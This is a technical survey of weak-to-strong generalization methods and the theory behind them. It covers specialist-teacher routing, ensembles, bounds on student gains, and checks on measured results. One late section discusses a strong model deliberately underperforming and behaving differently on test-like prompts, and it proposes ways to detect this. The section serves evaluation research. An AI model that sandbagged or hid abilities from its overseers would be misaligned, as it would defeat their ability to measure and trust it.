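In *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a small specialist model writes a draft that GPT-4 then revises. The specialist is a version of Llama-3-8B trained on correct answers for each subject. On medical questions, the pair reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the specialist alone and 71.8% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. On ethics questions, the pair reached 68.3%, the specialist 64.3% and GPT-4 39.0%. Although it is called the weak model, the specialist was more accurate than GPT-4 on both tasks.

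## Assigning each example to one of several specialist weak teachers

The small medical model that outscored GPT-4 was weak in general but strong in its own subject. Co-supervised learning uses several such specialists, with the aim of getting better labels than any single weak teacher could provide. The difficulty is choosing which specialist's label to use for each example without knowing the correct answer.

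### How a mixture of experts trains its router

The mixture of experts, which dates from 1991, handles a similar choice when correct labels are available. For an input $x$, the whole network gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $z$ is an expert, $p(z\mid x)$ is the router's weight for that expert, and $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the expert's probability for $y$.

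During training, the correct label determines how much credit each expert gets. Suppose the router weights two experts equally, and they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label. The first expert's share of the credit is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, so training shifts the router towards that expert for similar inputs. Calculating this share requires the correct label.

Voting needs no correct labels, but Liu and Alahi point out that voting and averaging fail when only one or a few of the teachers know the answer. This is normal when the teachers specialize in different fields.

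### Letting the student choose its teacher

Liu and Alahi put the student's current prediction, $\hat y$, in place of the missing label. They assign each example to the specialist

$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z}\; p(z\mid x)\,p(\hat y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor can come from a classifier that recognizes which field an example belongs to. If there is no such classifier, every specialist gets the same value, and the rule picks whoever finds the student's prediction most probable. The full procedure is:

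1. Train the student on labels from one generalist teacher, as in the plain baseline.
2. Have the student predict a label for every example.
3. Use the formula to assign each example to a specialist.
4. Take that specialist's own top label, which may differ from the student's prediction.
5. Discard labels that fail two agreement checks.
6. Train the student on the labels that remain.
7. Repeat from step 2 with a larger set of narrower specialists.

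The alternation follows expectation-maximization, a standard method for estimating two unknowns by using the current guess at one to improve the guess at the other. Here the unknowns are the right label and the right teacher for each example.

Suppose three teachers specialize in photographs, paintings and sketches, and the student labels a sketch of a dog as "wolf". The teachers give "wolf" probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, so the rule chooses the sketch specialist. That specialist's top label is "dog", at 0.50, so "dog" becomes the training label. The student's guess was wrong but close enough to select a teacher that could correct it.

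The agreement checks are meant to remove examples that no teacher can label. Liu and Alahi train a separate local student for each specialist. One check compares the specialist's label with the local student's prediction, and the other compares the local student's prediction with the main student's. They drop the example if either pair differs too much.

The amount of disagreement allowed between a specialist and the student matters a great deal. Liu and Alahi use agreement within the top three classes, so a specialist's label can still replace the student's on a close call such as dog or wolf. Requiring the top labels to match exactly would discard many of the corrections that make specialists useful.

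### When the student and a teacher share a mistake

The procedure can reinforce the student's errors. Suppose the student is again given a sketch of a dog and confidently classifies it as a wolf. This time the sketch specialist gives "dog" 0.85 and "wolf" 0.10, while the photograph specialist, which is unreliable on sketches, gives "wolf" 0.80. If the first factors are equal, the rule picks the photograph specialist because 0.80 is more than 0.10. The student is then trained on the label "wolf" and becomes more confident in its error.

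The agreement checks would probably keep this label, since the chosen teacher and the students it trains are likely to agree. The checks detect only disagreement, so they can't catch an error that the teacher and students share.

A good field classifier would help here. If it gave the sketch specialist 0.90 and the photograph specialist 0.05, the products would be 0.09 and 0.04, and the rule would choose correctly. The classifier needs examples labelled by field, but these are often much easier to get than correct answers.

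There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that unlabelled data can settle the choice. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn linearly from a weighted mixture of teachers. They show that a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine its value, because a student may absorb some of the teacher's errors and filter out others. In one example, the teachers have the same average squared error in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

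Another of their examples shows why more unlabelled data doesn't help. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent, each +1 or −1 at random. A teacher's label is $2u + z + v$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$.

| True answer | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $u/2 + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-u/2 - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

A student trained on this teacher's labels is worse than the teacher in the first case and better in the second. The inputs, the teacher's labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, so it is impossible to determine which case is true from any amount of unlabelled data. Li and Cai add a second teacher for which the outcomes are reversed, and the best weighting of the two teachers then also depends on which case is true.

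A few correct labels can resolve this. In their analysis, the number of labels needed to choose good weights depends on how many independent differences between the teachers remain unresolved. With eight teachers, there are at most seven such differences, however large the student is. The theorems suggest that a small labelled sample is more useful than another round of assignment, but they cover fixed weights and squared error, not a separate choice for each image, so they don't prove that Liu and Alahi's rule must fail.

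### Results on images

Liu and Alahi gave every teacher the AlexNet image encoder and the student the much stronger DINOv2 encoder. With a single AlexNet teacher, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as they made the teacher less accurate, and they hoped specialists would slow this decline. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

The ImageNet experiments compared groups of two, four and eight specialists. The student learned from 40,000 images that the teachers had not trained on and was tested on another 10,000. DomainNet shows objects in six visual styles, and the experiments on it used two specialists with three styles each, then six specialists with one style each. The student learned from 80,000 of its images and was tested on 20,000.

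With a perfect router, each doubling of the number of ImageNet teachers raised label accuracy by more than 5 points, so eight teachers gave a gain of more than 15 points over one. The student's assignments achieved about two thirds of this improvement. Accuracy was still rising at eight teachers.

However, the perfect router on ImageNet reveals much of the answer. Because the specialists divide up the classes, knowing the right specialist narrows 1,000 possible labels to 125. Even teachers who guessed at random would go from 0.1% to 0.8% accuracy. Choosing a teacher is also a rough classification of the image, so if the student's guess falls in the wrong group of classes, the right specialist is unlikely to be chosen. DomainNet is a better model of a team of human experts, since a style such as "sketch" is visible without knowing what the sketch shows.

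More accurate labels led to better students, and the agreement checks helped in every setting. With eight specialists and both checks, the student beat the single-teacher baseline on ImageNet by "more than 15% in performance gap recovery". With six specialists on DomainNet, the gain was 17% when each teacher output a single class and 14% when it output scores for all classes. Going from two to six teachers improved results especially when the checks were used.

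The wording is unclear about whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If the PGR with one teacher were 40%, a gain of 15 percentage points would raise it to 55%, but a relative gain of 15% would raise it only to 46%. The phrase "in performance gap recovery" fits percentage points somewhat better. Liu and Alahi give the PGR values only in charts, so anyone quoting the gain should first read both values off the chart.

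The baseline was one generalist teacher, so the experiments show that a group of specialists with routing is better than one generalist, but not that routing is the best way to use the group. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers trained the specialists on correct labels and set the boundaries between specialties themselves. Liu and Alahi say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to language understanding, text generation or reward modelling.

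### Combining teachers without choosing between them

A simpler option is to let all the teachers contribute to every label. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models by combining the teachers' predictions for each token. Each new teacher's training focuses on what the earlier ones got wrong, as in boosting, rather than on an assigned subject.

1. Fine-tune a weak model on easy questions with correct answers.
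2. Measure its error rate $\epsilon_t$ over the tokens of those answers, counting heavily weighted tokens more.
3. Give the model a voting weight $\alpha_t$, and raise the weight of every token it got wrong by a factor of $e^{\alpha_t}$.
4. Train the next model on tokens sampled according to the new weights, and repeat for up to five models.
5. Have the models answer hard questions together, adding up their weighted probabilities for each next token.
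6. Train the strong student on these answers, along with the easy questions and their correct answers.

The voting weight is

$$\alpha_t = \log\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t} + \log\frac{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}{1-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is the weak model's error rate before fine-tuning. If that was 60%, an expert with an error rate of 40% gets a weight of 0.81 and one with 50% gets 0.41. An expert no better than the original model would get zero, and the procedure stops there. Ordinary boosting requires each model to be right more than half the time, which is often too much to ask of a small model on hard questions.

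In the main experiments, the experts were versions of Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent on hard multiple-choice questions from three datasets. All the students except the last also trained on the correctly labelled easy questions.

| Model | ARC (science) | Quartz (qualitative reasoning) | Math-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak expert | 43.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
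| Ensemble of weak experts | 45.8 | 82.0 | 37.0 |
| Student, easy questions only | 45.4 | 82.5 | 49.0 |
| Student, with one expert's labels | 45.4 | 83.3 | 55.9 |
| Student, with the ensemble's labels | 46.7 | 85.7 | 59.7 |
| Student, correct labels for hard questions | 51.2 | 87.5 | 60.9 |

On ARC, one expert's labels added nothing to what the student had learned from easy questions, while the ensemble's labels added 1.3 points. On Math-MC, the ensemble's advantage over a single expert was 3.9 points. (The paper's running text gives 1.17 points, but that is the remaining gap between the student and the model with correct labels.) These gains are more consistent than those of Sang and colleagues, who found that boosting GPT-2 models did not help the students at all.

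Agrawal and colleagues also tried pairs of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The ensemble helped except where the models were too small to learn much. But the method has to train the experts one after another, run every expert for every token when generating labels, and use a labelled validation set to choose the number of experts. Adding up next-token probabilities also requires the experts to share a vocabulary.

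*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) includes a baseline without that restriction. Three or five weak models from different families each write an answer, and Qwen-7B trains on all of the answers with a weight for each model.

An even simpler method is to keep only the labels on which two independent teachers agree, but it is less dependable. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried it on question answering, their 13B OLMo2 student scored 2.0 points higher than with randomly selected labels, but their 14B Qwen3 student scored 0.9 points lower. Their learned filter, which needs only one teacher, did better with both students.

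### Routing between language-model teachers

Later work has applied routing to language models, but none of the experiments below fully repeats the test that Liu and Alahi ran on images. Some use the known subject of each example to choose among weaker teachers. Others work without subject labels, but their teachers are about as large as the student or larger. None covers reward modelling.

When the subject is known, one student can learn the skills of several small specialists. Park and colleagues trained four 4B models, each on one kind of puzzle, and used them to teach a single 8B student, sending each puzzle to the matching specialist. Even with correct routing, a student that imitated the specialists averaged 43.1% over the course of training, below the specialists' own average of 44.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on all four kinds of puzzle, with an automatic checker and no teachers,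 reached 47.7%. Reverse distillation, which uses both the checker and the specialists, reached 58.8%.

Yu and colleagues sent mathematics problems to one 4B expert and programming problems to another. A single 8B student trained on both subjects using their constructed teachers reached 52.1% in mathematics and 61.1% in code, slightly better than two separate students with one teacher each.

*Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule most similar to Liu and Alahi's. At every token of the student's answer, it selects the teacher whose next-token probabilities are closest to the student's. The student was Qwen3-4B, and in one task each answer had to solve a competition mathematics problem and contain a correct program for a graphics processor. One teacher was good at mathematics and the other at such programs, and each was slightly or much worse than the student at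 the other's subject.

The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. In the second task, the student had to produce only the program and could reason at length first. A larger general reasoning model also replaced the mathematics teacher.

| How the teacher was chosen | Mathematics and program | Program only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the student | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| Most confident | 2.4 | 22.4 |
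| By section of the answer | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| One teacher throughout (better of the two) | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Student before training | 1.8 | 9.6 |

On the combined task, the nearest-teacher rule brought the student to about the level of the better teacher in each half. On the program-only task, choosing the most confident teacher worked better. Wei and colleagues explain that nearness is informative when the teachers are fine-tuned from the student's own base model, and that confidence is a better guide when they come from elsewhere. This explanation is incomplete, because the same programming specialist was a teacher in both tasks.

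A teacher's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether it suits an example. In *MOPD-Router* (2026), three 4B specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following taught a student of the same size. The mathematics teacher was more confident than the others almost regardless of the text, so a rule based on confidence kept favouring it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, that rule scored 50.5%, about the same as sending each prompt to the teacher for its labelled subject (50.6%). Giving all teachers equal weight scored 48.2%.

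A rule that favoured teachers that disagreed with the student did better, at 52.5%, provided the disagreement was about tokens to which both assigned high probability. This is nearly the reverse of choosing the nearest teacher. The best rule, at 54.6%, compared how training had changed each specialist teacher with how that teacher would now change the student, and gave more weight to teachers for which the two changes pointed in the same direction. A teacher's correction therefore counts for more when it reflects the teacher's specialist training than when the two models merely differ.

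When the researchers applied the best rule but allowed only the teacher for the labelled subject to contribute, the average fell from 54.6% to 51.8%. In one answer that mixed calculation, Python code and a required output format, the weight moved from the mathematics teacher to the code teacher and then towards the instruction-following teacher as the text changed.

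## Checking the assumptions behind a measured gain

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would do no better than the teacher, so every gain from weak labels depends on imperfect copying. Theorists have worked out conditions under which a student improves on its teacher by departing from it. Each condition suggests something to measure before trusting a gain or expecting it to carry over to tasks that nobody can grade.

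### Correcting wrong labels and covering new examples

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes pseudolabel correction, where the student gives the right answer on examples that its teacher labelled wrongly, from coverage expansion, where the student does well on examples that the teacher left unlabelled.

The teacher in their experiment was a simple rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that sees only word counts could copy this rule exactly, but it would then repeat every mistake and have to guess on the reviews the rule leaves unlabeled. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences with similar meanings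 in similar ways.

Suppose a positive review calls the villain "horrible", so the rule labels it negative. Many reviews with nearly the same meaning use "incredible" instead and are labeled correctly. If a student treats similar reviews alike, learning the wrong label would make it mislabel many of those reviews too, which would raise its training error.

This works only if wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property called expansion. For a student that always gives neighbouring examples the same answer, a simplified form of the theorem is

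$$\text{student's error} \le D + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate, $D$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and $c$ measures expansion. If $\alpha$ is 0.20, $D$ is 0.18 and $c$ is 0.9, the student's error is at most 0.11. If $c$ is only 0.5, the limit is 0.23, which is above the teacher's error rate and so doesn't guarantee any improvement.

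The table gives the measured expansion and the error rates. The student's figures are the worst of five runs.

| Reviews | Expansion | Teacher's error | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. If the two classes were equally common, its overall error would fall from 22% to 19.5%, and that average would hide the failure on positive reviews. Anyone reporting a gain should therefore break it down by class and by type of problem.

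Measuring expansion requires correct labels to identify which weak labels are wrong. Finding the worst-connected group of examples is also computationally intractable, so the researchers approximated it. An easier check is to paraphrase a few dozen examples that the teacher got wrong. If the teacher also mislabels most of the paraphrases, the student has little to correct those errors with.

### When disagreement is an improvement

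For tasks with numerical answers, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simpler guarantee. Let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student differs from the teacher by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06, provided that the functions the student can learn form a convex set that includes the truth. Training moves the student to the function in that set nearest the teacher. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth then form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the bound follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

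The proof makes three assumptions:

- The set of learnable functions is convex, so the average of any two functions in it is also in it.
- The student can represent the true answer exactly.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the teacher over the whole distribution of data.

Training only a model's final linear layer satisfies the first assumption, but fine-tuning the whole network generally does not. The second is impossible to confirm on a task that nobody can grade. Training on a finite sample or stopping early to avoid overfitting violates the third.

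In Li and Cai's example of a student that does worse than its teacher, the second assumption fails. The teacher's error is 3.25 and the disagreement is 1, so the inequality would limit the student's error to 2.25. The student's actual error is 4.25 because the true answer depends on a variable the student cannot use.

Charikar and colleagues also tried using the formula to choose among eight teachers for predicting molecular properties. They subtracted the disagreement from each teacher's error and picked the teacher with the lowest result. This found the best teacher on two of three datasets. On one of those two, however, the formula gave a limit of −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's actual error was 1.39. On the third dataset, the rule chose a teacher whose student had an error of 5.00, while another teacher's student had an error of 3.84. The formula can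 help shortlist teachers, but it can't replace measuring the student's error.

Disagreement can also mean that the student has got worse. In a simulation, swapping the small and large networks made the disagreement match the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened without a swap when the large network had too little pretraining data to learn good representations. A team therefore needs separate evidence that the student's representations are better before it counts disagreement as progress.

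In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) relax some of the earlier assumptions. They extend the result to classification with the usual cross-entropy loss. They also avoid assuming convexity by considering weighted averages of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. A single fully fine-tuned model doesn't benefit from this averaging.

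### Limits on accuracy and calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived limits for classification that hold without convexity:

$$\left|E_{\text{student}} - E_{\text{teacher}}\right| \le C\sqrt{D}$$

Each $E$ measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the truth, $D$ measures how far the student's are from the teacher's, and $C$ is a constant. A student can be much better than its teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher, yet training on weak labels reduces disagreement. The limit applies in both directions, so the student can also be worse than its teacher. In one experiment, GPT-2-XL fell below the 91% accuracy of its much smaller teacher as training continued.

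They derived a similar limit for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. On yes-or-no questions, the calibration errors of student and teacher can differ by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$. Even a $D$ of 0.02 allows a difference of 14 percentage points, so a well-calibrated teacher doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated student.

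The larger models in these experiments tended to be worse calibrated, so a gain in accuracy doesn't mean the student's confidence can be trusted. A team that plans to use this confidence to filter labels, or to decide which answers a person should review, should first check its calibration on a labelled sample.

### What pretraining has to supply

The theorems above mostly assume that the student already has good representations. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when those representations appear during pretraining. They took 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each to recognize the more helpful or the more harmless of two responses, using preference labels from a 1B model of the same family.

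Students built on the earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 for Pythia, did not beat their teacher. Performance rose with further pretraining, then levelled off with some fluctuation. Likewise, in the paper's mathematical model, a student that starts from random parameters fails even with correct labels, while one that starts close enough to the right solution can overcome the teacher's errors.

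The accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, predicted a checkpoint's success better than pretraining loss did. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in success. This is partly expected, because the students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations. The relationship may be weaker for fully fine-tuned models.

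*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) is a theoretical study in which the student's features can change during training. The student is a two-layer network whose pretraining has narrowed each task down to a small group of possible features without identifying the right one. A weak teacher that specializes in the task can then guide the student to that feature. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the number of dimensions in the small group, regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. If $s$ is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

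Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student can keep its features for other tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels may destroy related features. But ordinary fine-tuning also uses different inputs and does not transform the labels in the same way, so the theorem doesn't show that weak labels by themselves protect other abilities. Those abilities are still worth testing before and after training.

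The OpenAI study contains some direct evidence that weak labels bring out existing features. On a set of language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original strong model's activations. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%.

A linear probe trained on a small set of correct labels can help diagnose why a student performs poorly. If the probe is much more accurate than the student's own answers, the student already has the relevant information, and a better training method may teach it to use that information. If the probe does no better, the student may lack the knowledge or may represent it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

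### Human-level answers in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues warn about human-level answers in the pretraining text, and their warning probably applies to many of their own language tasks. With the largest models, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning, which suggests these abilities were easy to elicit.

OpenAI's experiment with AlexNet as supervisor partly addresses this concern, because the students had learned from images without category labels. Pretraining therefore doesn't have to include the answers. But the categories were ordinary objects that people can recognize, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that no person has.

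A team can look for leakage by comparing the gain on familiar tasks with the gain on new ones of similar difficulty, such as problems written after the model's training cutoff or puzzles with invented rules. A much smaller gain on the new tasks would suggest that the original result depended on familiar material. Even a gain that holds on the new tasks is evidence only about problems whose answers people can check.

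### Human errors may be easier to imitate

Pretraining on human writing gives a model extensive training in predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, but no comparable training in predicting GPT-2's mistakes. Students might therefore copy human supervisors' errors more readily than they copied the small models' errors in the experiments.

OpenAI's researchers tested how much the type of error could matter by varying it while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. In one experiment, the supervisors were linear classifiers that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their mistakes exactly. The student ended up only slightly more accurate than these supervisors. When the researchers replaced the mistakes with random ones, the student became far more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

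A more extreme test added the weak supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) dropped from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

The main reply is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes in OpenAI's ordinary experiments. That is encouraging for supervision by small models, but students might still copy the mistakes of human supervisors, which are well represented in the pretraining data.

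A team can test directly whether a strong model learns to imitate human errors by collecting labels from people on questions that they often get wrong but that have known answers. The team trains one copy of the model on these labels and another on labels with the same number of random errors, then tests both on new questions that people get wrong. If the first copy gives the people's wrong answer much more often than the second, it has learned to imitate them, and a gain measured with a small model as supervisor would overstate what human supervision can achieve.

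### Mistakes that supervisor and student share

A student can't learn to correct a mistake if its own knowledge and its supervisor's labels point to the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models are, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{observed}} - A_{\text{expected}}}{1 - A_{\text{expected}}}$$

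Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 94% of questions, $\kappa$ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Out of every 100 questions, the first model gets 10 wrong, and the second model gets 7 of those same questions wrong. The full measure uses the models' probabilities and, on multiple-choice questions, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

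Goel and colleagues studied 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and found that students gained less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisors. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the models. Similarity then accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation. They caution that the correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the smaller gains.

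Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the supervisor teaches the student some new things as well as eliciting what it already knows. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a strong model trained on correct labels got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. On questions that the supervisor got right but that strong model got wrong, the student was still right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this second figure to knowledge that the supervisor passed on. Some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same model can differ on borderline questions. A second run with a different set of correct labels would show how large that effect is.

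The usual ceiling, the accuracy of a model trained on correct labels, is too low if a student can learn from its supervisor. In these experiments, the supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students 82.5% and the models trained on correct labels 86.3%, so the students closed about 46% of the gap. Counting every answer that either the supervisor or the model trained on correct labels got right raises the ceiling to 89.2%. With that ceiling, the students closed only 33% of the gap.

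Models may share more errors as they improve. Among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

Model judges also favoured answers from models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This is a concern for debate because Elasky and colleagues used a judge from the debaters' own model family in all five pairings they tested.

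Agreement between similar models is weak evidence that a label is right. A sample with known correct answers can show how often the supervisor and student give the same wrong answer, and whether a supervisor from another model family would have caught the error. Without such a sample, high agreement could mean that both models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

### Shortcuts and changed data

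A student may learn a feature that happens to go with the right answer. For example, it could count words such as "incredible" and "horrible". Some shortcuts are very easy to learn. When OpenAI's researchers put all the label errors on the longest questions, students learned these errors much faster than a small model's natural mistakes. Easy-to-hard generalization carries the same danger. Canavan and colleagues' graders for political statements followed the speaker's leaning more closely than the facts.

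A student's score on an ordinary test set may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut. If the shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of the questions, a student that relies on it entirely scores 90% and gets all the remaining questions wrong. Reporting results on those remaining questions separately would expose the shortcut, and a team can write more of them by changing the suspected feature while keeping the right answer the same. This only works for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

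A gain can also disappear when the data change, because the guarantees above apply to the distribution on which the models were compared. Students sometimes cope with such a change. In the film review experiment, the student misclassified only 16% and 29% of reviews that contained neither telltale word or equal numbers of both, although it had never trained on such reviews. But these reviews came from the same collection as the rest, and a new source could differ in more ways.

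To test for this, a team can leave an entire source, time period or subject out of training and use it for the final test. It should measure the supervisor and the ceiling again on the new data, and report accuracy as well as PGR. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 60%, 75% and 80% on the original data, and 55%, 65% and 66% on the new data. The student's PGR rises from 75% to 91% even though its accuracy falls by 10 points.

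### A student that withholds its ability

All these checks assume that the strong model uses the abilities that training or testing requires. If it deliberately performs below its best, the measurements could be misleading. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, its student 70% and the ceiling run 75%, which gives a PGR of 67%. If the strong model could have scored 90% but held back during the ceiling run, the student has recovered only 33% of the true gap.

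Training on weak labels does little to stop a model from performing below its ability. A student that reproduces the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, fits the labels perfectly, so training doesn't push it to do better. Training on correct labels penalizes those mistakes, but it is possible only for problems whose answers somebody knows.

Kenton and colleagues' debate training overrode an instruction to give deceptive wrong answers, but that was a mild test. A harder test would be to train a strong model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then apply the weak-supervision method without the password. Researchers would know what the model can do, so they could measure how much of the hidden ability the method recovers.

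A model with no known hidden ability may have been holding back on purpose if its accuracy jumps suddenly after training on a handful of new correct examples, especially if it passes its supposed ceiling. Another warning sign is a consistent difference in accuracy between prompts that look like a test and equally difficult prompts that look like ordinary work. Neither sign proves that the model held back on purpose, since a jump can also occur when earlier prompts failed to elicit the ability, for example because they were badly worded.

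Leike raised the hardest case, in which a model recognizes that nobody can evaluate its work and exploits this. A team can imitate this case with tasks that appear impossible to grade but whose answers the team has kept private. If the model does worse on these than on openly gradable tasks of the same difficulty, its test scores are a poor guide to its unsupervised work. Equal performance is inconclusive, because the model may have worked out that somebody had the answers.

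## Choosing a method and comparing results fairly

The checks above apply to any weak-supervision method, but the four methods need very different things to get started. The table summarizes the main experiments on each: those by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues on debate, Sun and colleagues on easy-to-hard generalization, Zhou and colleagues on weak-to-strong search, and Liu and Alahi on co-supervised learning.

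| | Debate | Easy-to-hard generalization | Weak-to-strong search | Co-supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision needed | A judge that can check a specific objection | Reliable labels for easy problems | A small model before and after preference training | Specialist teachers that together cover the task |
| Access to the strong model | Its answers, or its parameters if it trains on verdicts | Its answers, or its parameters if it trains on scores | Samples that continue a given text | Its final layer at least |
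| What is trained | Nothing, or one model as both solver and critic | The solution writer and the grader | The small model, unless a pair already exists | The specialists, then the student |
| Training cost | None, or slower reinforcement learning | Two fine-tuning runs | None with an existing pair | Several rounds of student training |
| Cost in use | A critique and a verdict per answer, or nothing extra after training | Many samples per problem, or nothing extra after training | Several answers' worth of text per answer | Nothing extra |
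| Where correct labels entered | Scoring verdicts, finding the peak of each training run | Easy problems, and the choice of when to stop reinforcement learning | No correct answers exist for these tasks | Training the specialists, final scoring |
| Tasks tested | Code, puzzles, mathematics | Mathematics, code | Film reviews, summaries, following instructions | Image classification |
| Most telling failure | Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate | The best training runs solved only 3 more of 262 hard problems | Best-of-4 gave most of the gain for one commercial model | The student's choices gave only two thirds of the label improvement from perfect routing |

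The row on correct labels shows what a team would need to repeat each result. For example, Liu and Alahi's specialists learned from correct labels, so a team would need labelled data in every specialty or experts who are already competent.

### An order of decisions

A team can start from what it already has and take the first option that fits:

1. If a program can check the answers, use it to select answers or to reward the model. Weak supervision is unnecessary.
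2. If the strong model is already good enough with a careful prompt or a majority vote, stop there.
3. If reliable answers exist for easier problems of the same kind, train a grader on them. Keep the grader only if it beats a majority vote on the hardest solved problems, which should stay out of its training.
4. If a person or an older model can check a specific objection, add one critique from the strong model. Continue only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's claims.
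5. If several experts cover different fields and the field of each example is known, send each example to the matching expert. If the fields are unknown, average the experts' labels first and let the student choose its teacher only if that works better.
6. If the goal is a style or a preference and a small model has already learned it, use the small pair's score to pick the best of several complete answers. Move to chunk-by-chunk search only if it does better at the same cost.
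7. If the only supervisor is a general weak labeller, filter its labels and train on the rest.

A team with solved easy problems and a capable judge can try both the grader and debate. The grader comes first because the team can test it with labels it already has, and because scoring an answer takes less computation than writing a critique.

Whichever option fits, it is safer to try selecting among finished answers before training the strong model on the same scores, because the model cannot learn the scorer's errors during selection. Training makes sense once selection has produced a clear gain, or when generating many answers for every question would take too much compute.

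None of this works without some correct answers to the real task. A team that has none should obtain a small sample before choosing a method, even if experts need days to produce it.

### Numbers that cannot be ranked

The headline results for these methods use different measures, so a higher number doesn't mean a better method.

| Measure | Example | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 76%, model judge with debate (Khan and colleagues) | How often the judge picks the right one of two answers, where guessing scores 50% |
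| Performance gap recovered (PGR) | 45%, debate training (Kenton and colleagues) | A share of the distance between two other scores |
| Benchmark accuracy | 52.5%, grader with 1,024 samples (Sun and colleagues) | How many problems the strong model solves, where guessing scores close to 0% |
| Preference win rate | 37.9%, search with Llama-3-70B-Instruct (Zhou and colleagues) | How often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the answer to its own |

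Judge accuracy describes the supervisor, while the other three measures describe the strong model. A judge can be right 76% of the time about answers from a model that has learned nothing from the judge's verdicts. Elasky and colleagues' macro-F1, a fifth measure, also describes the judge.

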